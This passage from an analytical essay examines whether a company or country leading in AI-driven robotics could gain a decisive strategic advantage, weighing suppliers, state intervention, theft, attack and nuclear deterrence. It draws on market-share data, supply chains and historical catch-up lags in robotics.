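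Suppliers could demand a large share of the profits. ASML, for example, could do so because it could wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI company instead. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI would get around this by buying ASML, hiring its staff, stealing its data or outbidding it for its own suppliers. Davidson doubts that theft would work, because such firms keep their secrets in people's heads and on computers without an internet connection. He expects rebuilding ASML's factories from its suppliers' parts to take many months, which is most of the lead. In *Android Dreams*, the first company with a general robot model also fails to control the market, partly because China builds most of the robots.

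The state is probably the biggest obstacle to a decisive lead. A company on its way to owning most of the world's industry would face antitrust cases, and its government would have strong security reasons to stop it, since factories that build robots can also build weapons. Forethought's essay suggests the company would lobby, fight in court and try to make the government dependent on its services. It would have to keep this up while everyone could see its factories spreading.

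Nationalisation would end the company's independence, but the country would keep its lead, and the government might use it better than the company could. Kokotajlo pointed out in the discussion of his 2019 argument that a company which keeps its discoveries secret earns less than one that sells them, so it risks falling behind as the economy booms. A government doesn't have that problem, because it can tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project.

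In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who is generally sceptical of such scenarios, accepts that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doesn't think the same of a corporation. Kokotajlo answers that a corporation wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take control of the government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". Small groups have taken over states before, so this can't be ruled out. But this route depends on politics, and a lead in robots helps much less with lobbying than a lead in persuasive AI would.

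### Rivals that steal or attack

None of these calculations allows for rivals that respond with force. Some models of AI races assume that a lead is decisive rather than testing whether it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets the second mover's payoff at roughly zero, on the grounds that superintelligence will dominate everything from research to weapons. That assumption may be useful for studying why countries race, but it isn't evidence that coming second is worthless.

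*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a lead would become decisive. With present security, companies can't prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models, so a rival may catch up by copying the files. States that expect to be subjugated may also resort to sabotage or military attack. Theft is probably less damaging to a lead in robots than to a lead in software, because a stolen model doesn't include the factories. But a lead in robots is more vulnerable to attack, since the industry needs mines, power lines and gear plants, which are far easier to find and bomb than copies of a model.

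Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to turning wealth into domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. By this standard, even the 100-fold gap in RAND's simulations wouldn't be a decisive strategic advantage.

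Davidson agreed that he should have dealt with deterrence. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and would eventually be able to destroy or block its rivals' nuclear forces. That may be true once the country has billions of advanced robots, but its rivals' weapons would still work when it has 100,000 and for most of the time in between. If the rivals believed that the leader meant to leave them behind for good, they would have the strongest reason to attack early, while it still had few robots. They would have about a decade to decide if the number of robots doubled every year, and about a year if it doubled every month.

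## How long leads last in robotics today

Today's robot market offers some evidence about how quickly rivals catch up, which is one of the biggest unknowns in these models. China has a large and growing lead over other countries in making humanoids, but Chinese companies overtake one another quickly. This evidence is limited because nobody yet sells a robot that can do most manual jobs, and the companies that sell the most robots for dancing may not be the first to sell robots that do useful work.

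### Market shares

Two research firms have published shipments by company for the first half of 2026. The second column gives Smart Analytics Global's figures, as reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

| Company | Counterpoint Research | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 (over 43%) | 8,400 (44%) |
| Unitree | over 7,000 (31%) | 5,900 (31%) |
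| Galbot | over 1,100 (about 5%) | not given |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 (4.4%) | not given |
| Leju Robotics | 650 (2.9%) | not given |

All five companies are Chinese. Chinese makers had more than 97% of the market by the second count, while Barclays estimated their share at about 85% for 2025, according to Fortune. Tesla, Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in the South China Morning Post.

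The company shares are less certain than the two firms' agreement suggests. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors shipped over 30,000 humanoids in the same six months. If so, AgiBot's 9,700 would be at most 32% of the market.

It is also unclear when AgiBot took the lead. Smart Analytics Global puts Unitree first in 2025, but AgiBot cited an Omdia report that ranked AgiBot first that year, according to Caixin Global (2026). Part of the dispute is whether to count robots with wheels. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains that AgiBot's total includes them but Unitree refuses to call them humanoids, so Unitree may still lead in robots that walk. On the counts that include wheeled robots, Unitree lost the lead less than two years after May 2024, when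 it launched the G1, its first mass-produced humanoid.

Unitree's lead in four-legged robots is much firmer. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* gives it 67% of 2025 shipments, while Boston Dynamics made the top five with only a small share. Epoch AI puts Unitree's share at about 40% and estimates that 81,000 robots were made in 2025, which would mean Unitree made about 32,000 of them. But Unitree's prospectus reports sales of just over 33,000 for 2023 to 2025 combined, so Epoch AI's total is probably too high or its 40% figure is for a different period.

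### Who makes the parts

China's position is more uneven in parts than in finished robots. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* estimates shares of production capacity for the parts in robots' rotating joints. Other sources cover motors, gears and screws, though nobody seems to have reliable figures for world share in gears. Shipments of finished humanoids are the closest available measure of assembly.

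| Part or stage | Main suppliers | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets for motors | China 90% | McKinsey |
| Precision bearings | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | McKinsey |
| Position sensors | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | McKinsey |
| Power electronics | China 30%, Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | McKinsey |
| Coreless motors, a light, compact type | Swiss, German and American firms, over 70% | Jamestown Foundation's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* |
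| Strain wave gears | The Chinese firm Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of the Chinese market since 2018 | The Body Problem |
| High-precision ball screws | German and Japanese firms, 90% | MERICS |
| Finished humanoids | China 97% | WAM |

These shares don't measure how hard a supplier would be to replace. Tesla's Optimus would cost nearly three times as much without Chinese parts, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China*, but China still depends on Europe and Japan for the best screws. Counts of companies are an even weaker guide because they give a small sensor maker the same weight as a dominant magnet producer. One such count, by Morgan Stanley, found that 56 of 100 key firms in the supply chain are Chinese, according to Sun (2026).

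Many suppliers sell to several robot makers, which helps China more than it helps any one Chinese company. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the lidar maker Hesai supplies the same laser sensor to both Unitree and Galbot. It also reports that EYOU Robot sold 95,000 ready-made robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship over a million in 2026. A newcomer can buy such joints instead of spending years designing its own.

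### Control software

Boston Dynamics held one of the longest leads in control software. Its humanoid Atlas did a backflip in November 2017, and Unitree's H1 did one in March 2024, more than six years later. The comparison isn't exact, because Atlas used hydraulics and the H1 used electric motors. The lead earned Boston Dynamics little, since few customers needed a robot that could do backflips.

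Leads in learned control have been shorter. Google DeepMind introduced the first vision-language-action model, RT-2, in July 2023. In June 2024 a group led by researchers at Stanford released OpenVLA, a free model with 7 billion parameters. In their tests, its task success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2. Several researchers who had worked on RT-2 helped close the gap by working on OpenVLA too. Some of them also founded Physical Intelligence in 2024.

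Developers have also given their models away. Physical Intelligence described its first general model, π0, in October 2024 and released it openly about three months later. Nvidia released its humanoid model, GR00T N1, in March 2025. Unitree released a world model in September 2025 and a vision-language-action model in January 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. Open models can bring Nvidia and Unitree more sales, because Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Unitree sells robots to the researchers who use its models. But a company that expected a model to be decisive would have good reason to keep it private. Open models therefore show how fast followers can reach an older standard, and a leader's newest model may be well ahead.

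Published research spreads robot body designs in the same way. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher who worked at DeepMind, credits the MIT Cheetah project with establishing the four-legged design and advancing the motors that many robots now use. Unitree and Boston Dynamics both make four-legged robots of this kind.

### Data from working robots

Waymo has had the most durable lead of any company whose fleet learns from its own work. Tesla started its paid service, in Austin, almost five years after Waymo started its own, and Tesla still needed an employee in each car. But Tesla's customers had driven far more miles with its software than Waymo's cars had driven. If the volume of data were decisive, Tesla should have been ahead, so better sensors and careful preparation of each city probably explain much of Waymo's lead.

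Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting recordings, which total 22 years, gave it a data lead that others could match without a fleet of robots. At the rate it reached with hand-held devices in November 2025, Generalist AI would collect as much data in about 19 weeks. Ambi's recordings are still better for sorting parcels, but they don't prevent others from competing in general manipulation.

The scaling laws described earlier also suggest that a data lead brings limited benefits. With the exponent of 0.3 that fits Xiaomi's results, twice a rival's data reduces failures by 19%, ten times as much halves them, and a hundred times as much cuts them by three quarters. These reductions could still decide who wins a contract if the customer needs a very low failure rate. If each company's data doubles every six months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's data reaches the leader's present total in about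 20 months.

Chinese policy makes it harder for robot developers to keep training data to themselves. MERICS reports that large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate training data for start-ups. Robot makers may also get little data from the machines they sell, because a university that buys a humanoid can keep its own recordings.

### Manufacturing cost

The drone maker DJI built the best-documented lasting lead in a field close to robotics. According to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), DJI sold its first Phantom drone in January 2013 for $679, with no camera and a ten-minute flight time. Hobbyists bought it anyway, because building a comparable drone cost up to $1,200 and took dozens of hours. DJI spent the proceeds on better models and made its own flight controller, the hardest component to make. By 2016–17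 it had about 70% of the consumer market, and 3DR, GoPro and Parrot had left that market or were leaving.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, once worked at DJI, and his company has followed a similar plan with actuators. Its cheapest four-legged robot cost $45,000 in 2018, $15,000 in 2020 and $2,700 in 2021, and now costs $1,600 to $2,800. Boston Dynamics launched Spot at $74,500 in 2020 and never competed at those prices. The cheapest Unitree models are much smaller than Spot and can't do all the same work, so the price gap exaggerates Unitree's cost advantage. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Unitree can turn a new actuator design into a sample within weeks, while a Western company may need three months or more. That could matter more than today's prices, because a company with more design cycles per year should improve faster.

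Unitree's prospectus gives a less flattering picture of its humanoid business. Its average price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, while its gross margin fell from 87.7% to 63.2%. The cost of making each robot is

cost = price × (1 − gross margin)

which comes to about 73,000 yuan in 2023 and 61,000 in 2025. The price fell by 72% but the cost by only 16%, although Unitree had switched from selling mostly large robots to selling mostly smaller ones. Most of the price cut therefore came out of the profit on each robot. Unitree still has room to undercut newcomers, but a company with a secure lead wouldn't have had to give up so much of its margin. Gasgoo also reports that Unitree held only 20 Chinese invention patents in January 2026 and warned investors that it might be unable to stop others from copying its technology.

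iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, is a case of a lead that rivals took away. It dominated robot vacuum cleaners for more than a decade after 2002, until Chinese companies offered better navigation at lower prices. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy and agreed to hand ownership to its Chinese contract manufacturer. Tens of millions of robots in people's homes had not protected it.

Japan lost a national lead in a similar way. Its researchers built a robot that could read music and play the piano in 1984, and Honda presented a celebrated humanoid in 2000. At a humanoid conference in Tokyo in May 2026, investors were urging Japanese companies to look for niches Chinese rivals had left open, according to Vanguardia's *Por qué es casi imposible fabricar un robot sin China*. But Japan has kept part of its lead in components. Strain wave gears from China's Leaderdrive sometimes cost a third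 as much as those from Japan's Harmonic Drive, yet Knuhtsen and colleagues write that many people still consider Leaderdrive's gears less reliable after more than 20 years of work.

### Access to the strongest AI models

American companies have led in general-purpose robot models since RT-2, and MERICS judges that Chinese teams still lack equally general ones. Unitree seems to see this as its main weakness. Of the roughly $579 million it hopes to raise, it plans to spend $279 million on AI models, more than on robot bodies or a new factory, according to an unofficial translation of its prospectus (Unitree Robotics, 2026).

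The general models that robot models are built on are much easier to obtain. Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, a model of images and text that Google had released openly, even though Google was developing its own robot models. Any company that can pay for access can also use a general model such as GPT-6 Astra to plan a robot's work. The developer of the best general model would gain a lasting advantage in robots only if it kept that model for itself, which would mean giving up sales.

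A leading developer might not stay ahead for long. Epoch AI found that the lead on its general capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. It also found that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Such an index can't show how far ahead a company's unreleased models are.

### How long rivals took to match a first demonstration

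Nobody appears to have measured these lags systematically in robotics. The table gives four cases where the dates are reasonably clear.

| First demonstration | Match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas backflip, November 2017 | Unitree's H1, March 2024 | 6 years and 4 months |
| Waymo's public driverless taxis, October 2020 | Baidu's, in Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 | 22 months |
| Google DeepMind's RT-2, July 2023 | OpenVLA, June 2024 | 11 months |
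| Half-marathon in 2 hours and 41 minutes, April 2025 | Honor's robot in 50 minutes, April 2026 | 12 months or less |

Four cases are far too few for a meaningful average, and they don't include leads that nobody has matched yet. In the three cases other than the backflip, rivals took 11 to 22 months to catch up. If the number of robots doubled every year, a lag that long would leave the leader with two to four times as many robots as its rival.

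These lags are not directly comparable with the seven weeks on Epoch AI's index. A company can lose first place to a rival that is only slightly better, so the lead can change often even when each company needs many months to match the other's best work. The four-month lag of open models is a closer comparison, and robots took longer than that in every case except possibly the half-marathon.

A lead may last longer in physical products than in software. A company that trains a better language model can offer it to customers worldwide almost at once, while a robot maker with a better design first needs tools, suppliers and often a new factory. Buyers also write software for a particular robot, as many researchers have for Unitree's G1, and would have to redo some of that work if they switched. Unitree has led in four-legged robots for several years, far longer than any company has recently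 led in general AI.

Other features of hardware shorten a lead. Rivals can take a robot apart, but they can't do the same with a closed AI model that runs on its owner's servers. They can also buy the same joints and hire the same engineers. According to Xataka, AgiBot took about a year to go from its 1,000th robot to its 5,000th, then three months to reach its 10,000th. A follower can expand this quickly if a supply chain already exists, so a manufacturing lead is safest against rivals in countries without such a supply chain.

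### Government measures

China's government named embodied AI a priority in its 2025 work report and again in its plan for 2026 to 2030. MERICS reports that a national venture fund and three regional funds are to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or subsidise purchases of humanoids. In June 2026 regulators began urging local governments and state-owned companies to find industrial uses for humanoids.

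These policies strengthen the country's lead but make a lasting lead for one company less likely. China has around 150 humanoid makers, and public money and shared data help many of them stay in business. MERICS describes a price war in which companies are losing money. A lasting lead for one company could become more likely if weaker firms fail, and Smart Analytics Global expects pressure for mergers and closures to increase from 2027.

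The United States has mostly tried to keep Chinese robots out. In June 2026, the Defense Department added Unitree to its list of "Chinese Military Companies", which mainly limits business with the department. The import restrictions matter more. A month later, the Federal Communications Commission moved against foreign-made humanoids, and the restrictions also cover new four-legged robots, according to TrendForce. They protect American makers' home market, but researchers and start-ups have complained about losing access to affordable machines, according to *US robotics' problem is not 'Made in China'*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Meta have bought hundreds of Unitree G1s for research. Losing newer models could slow American work on robot software, where the country is strongest.

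China and the United States can also each cut off something the other needs. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Musk said that month that the magnet shortage was affecting Optimus. US export controls have not focused on the Nvidia chips that run inside many Chinese robots, partly because these chips are poorly suited to training large models in data centres. MERICS thinks that could change as the chips become more powerful. A cut-off could slow the other country until it developed replacements, but it would also give that country a strong reason to develop them.

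Linda Sui, founder of Smart Analytics Global, thinks the market may split into two increasingly separate halves. Companies would then find it harder to buy and copy each other's robots, so a technical lead might last longer. But the leader in each half would lose customers, suppliers and data from the other, making it harder for any company to dominate both.
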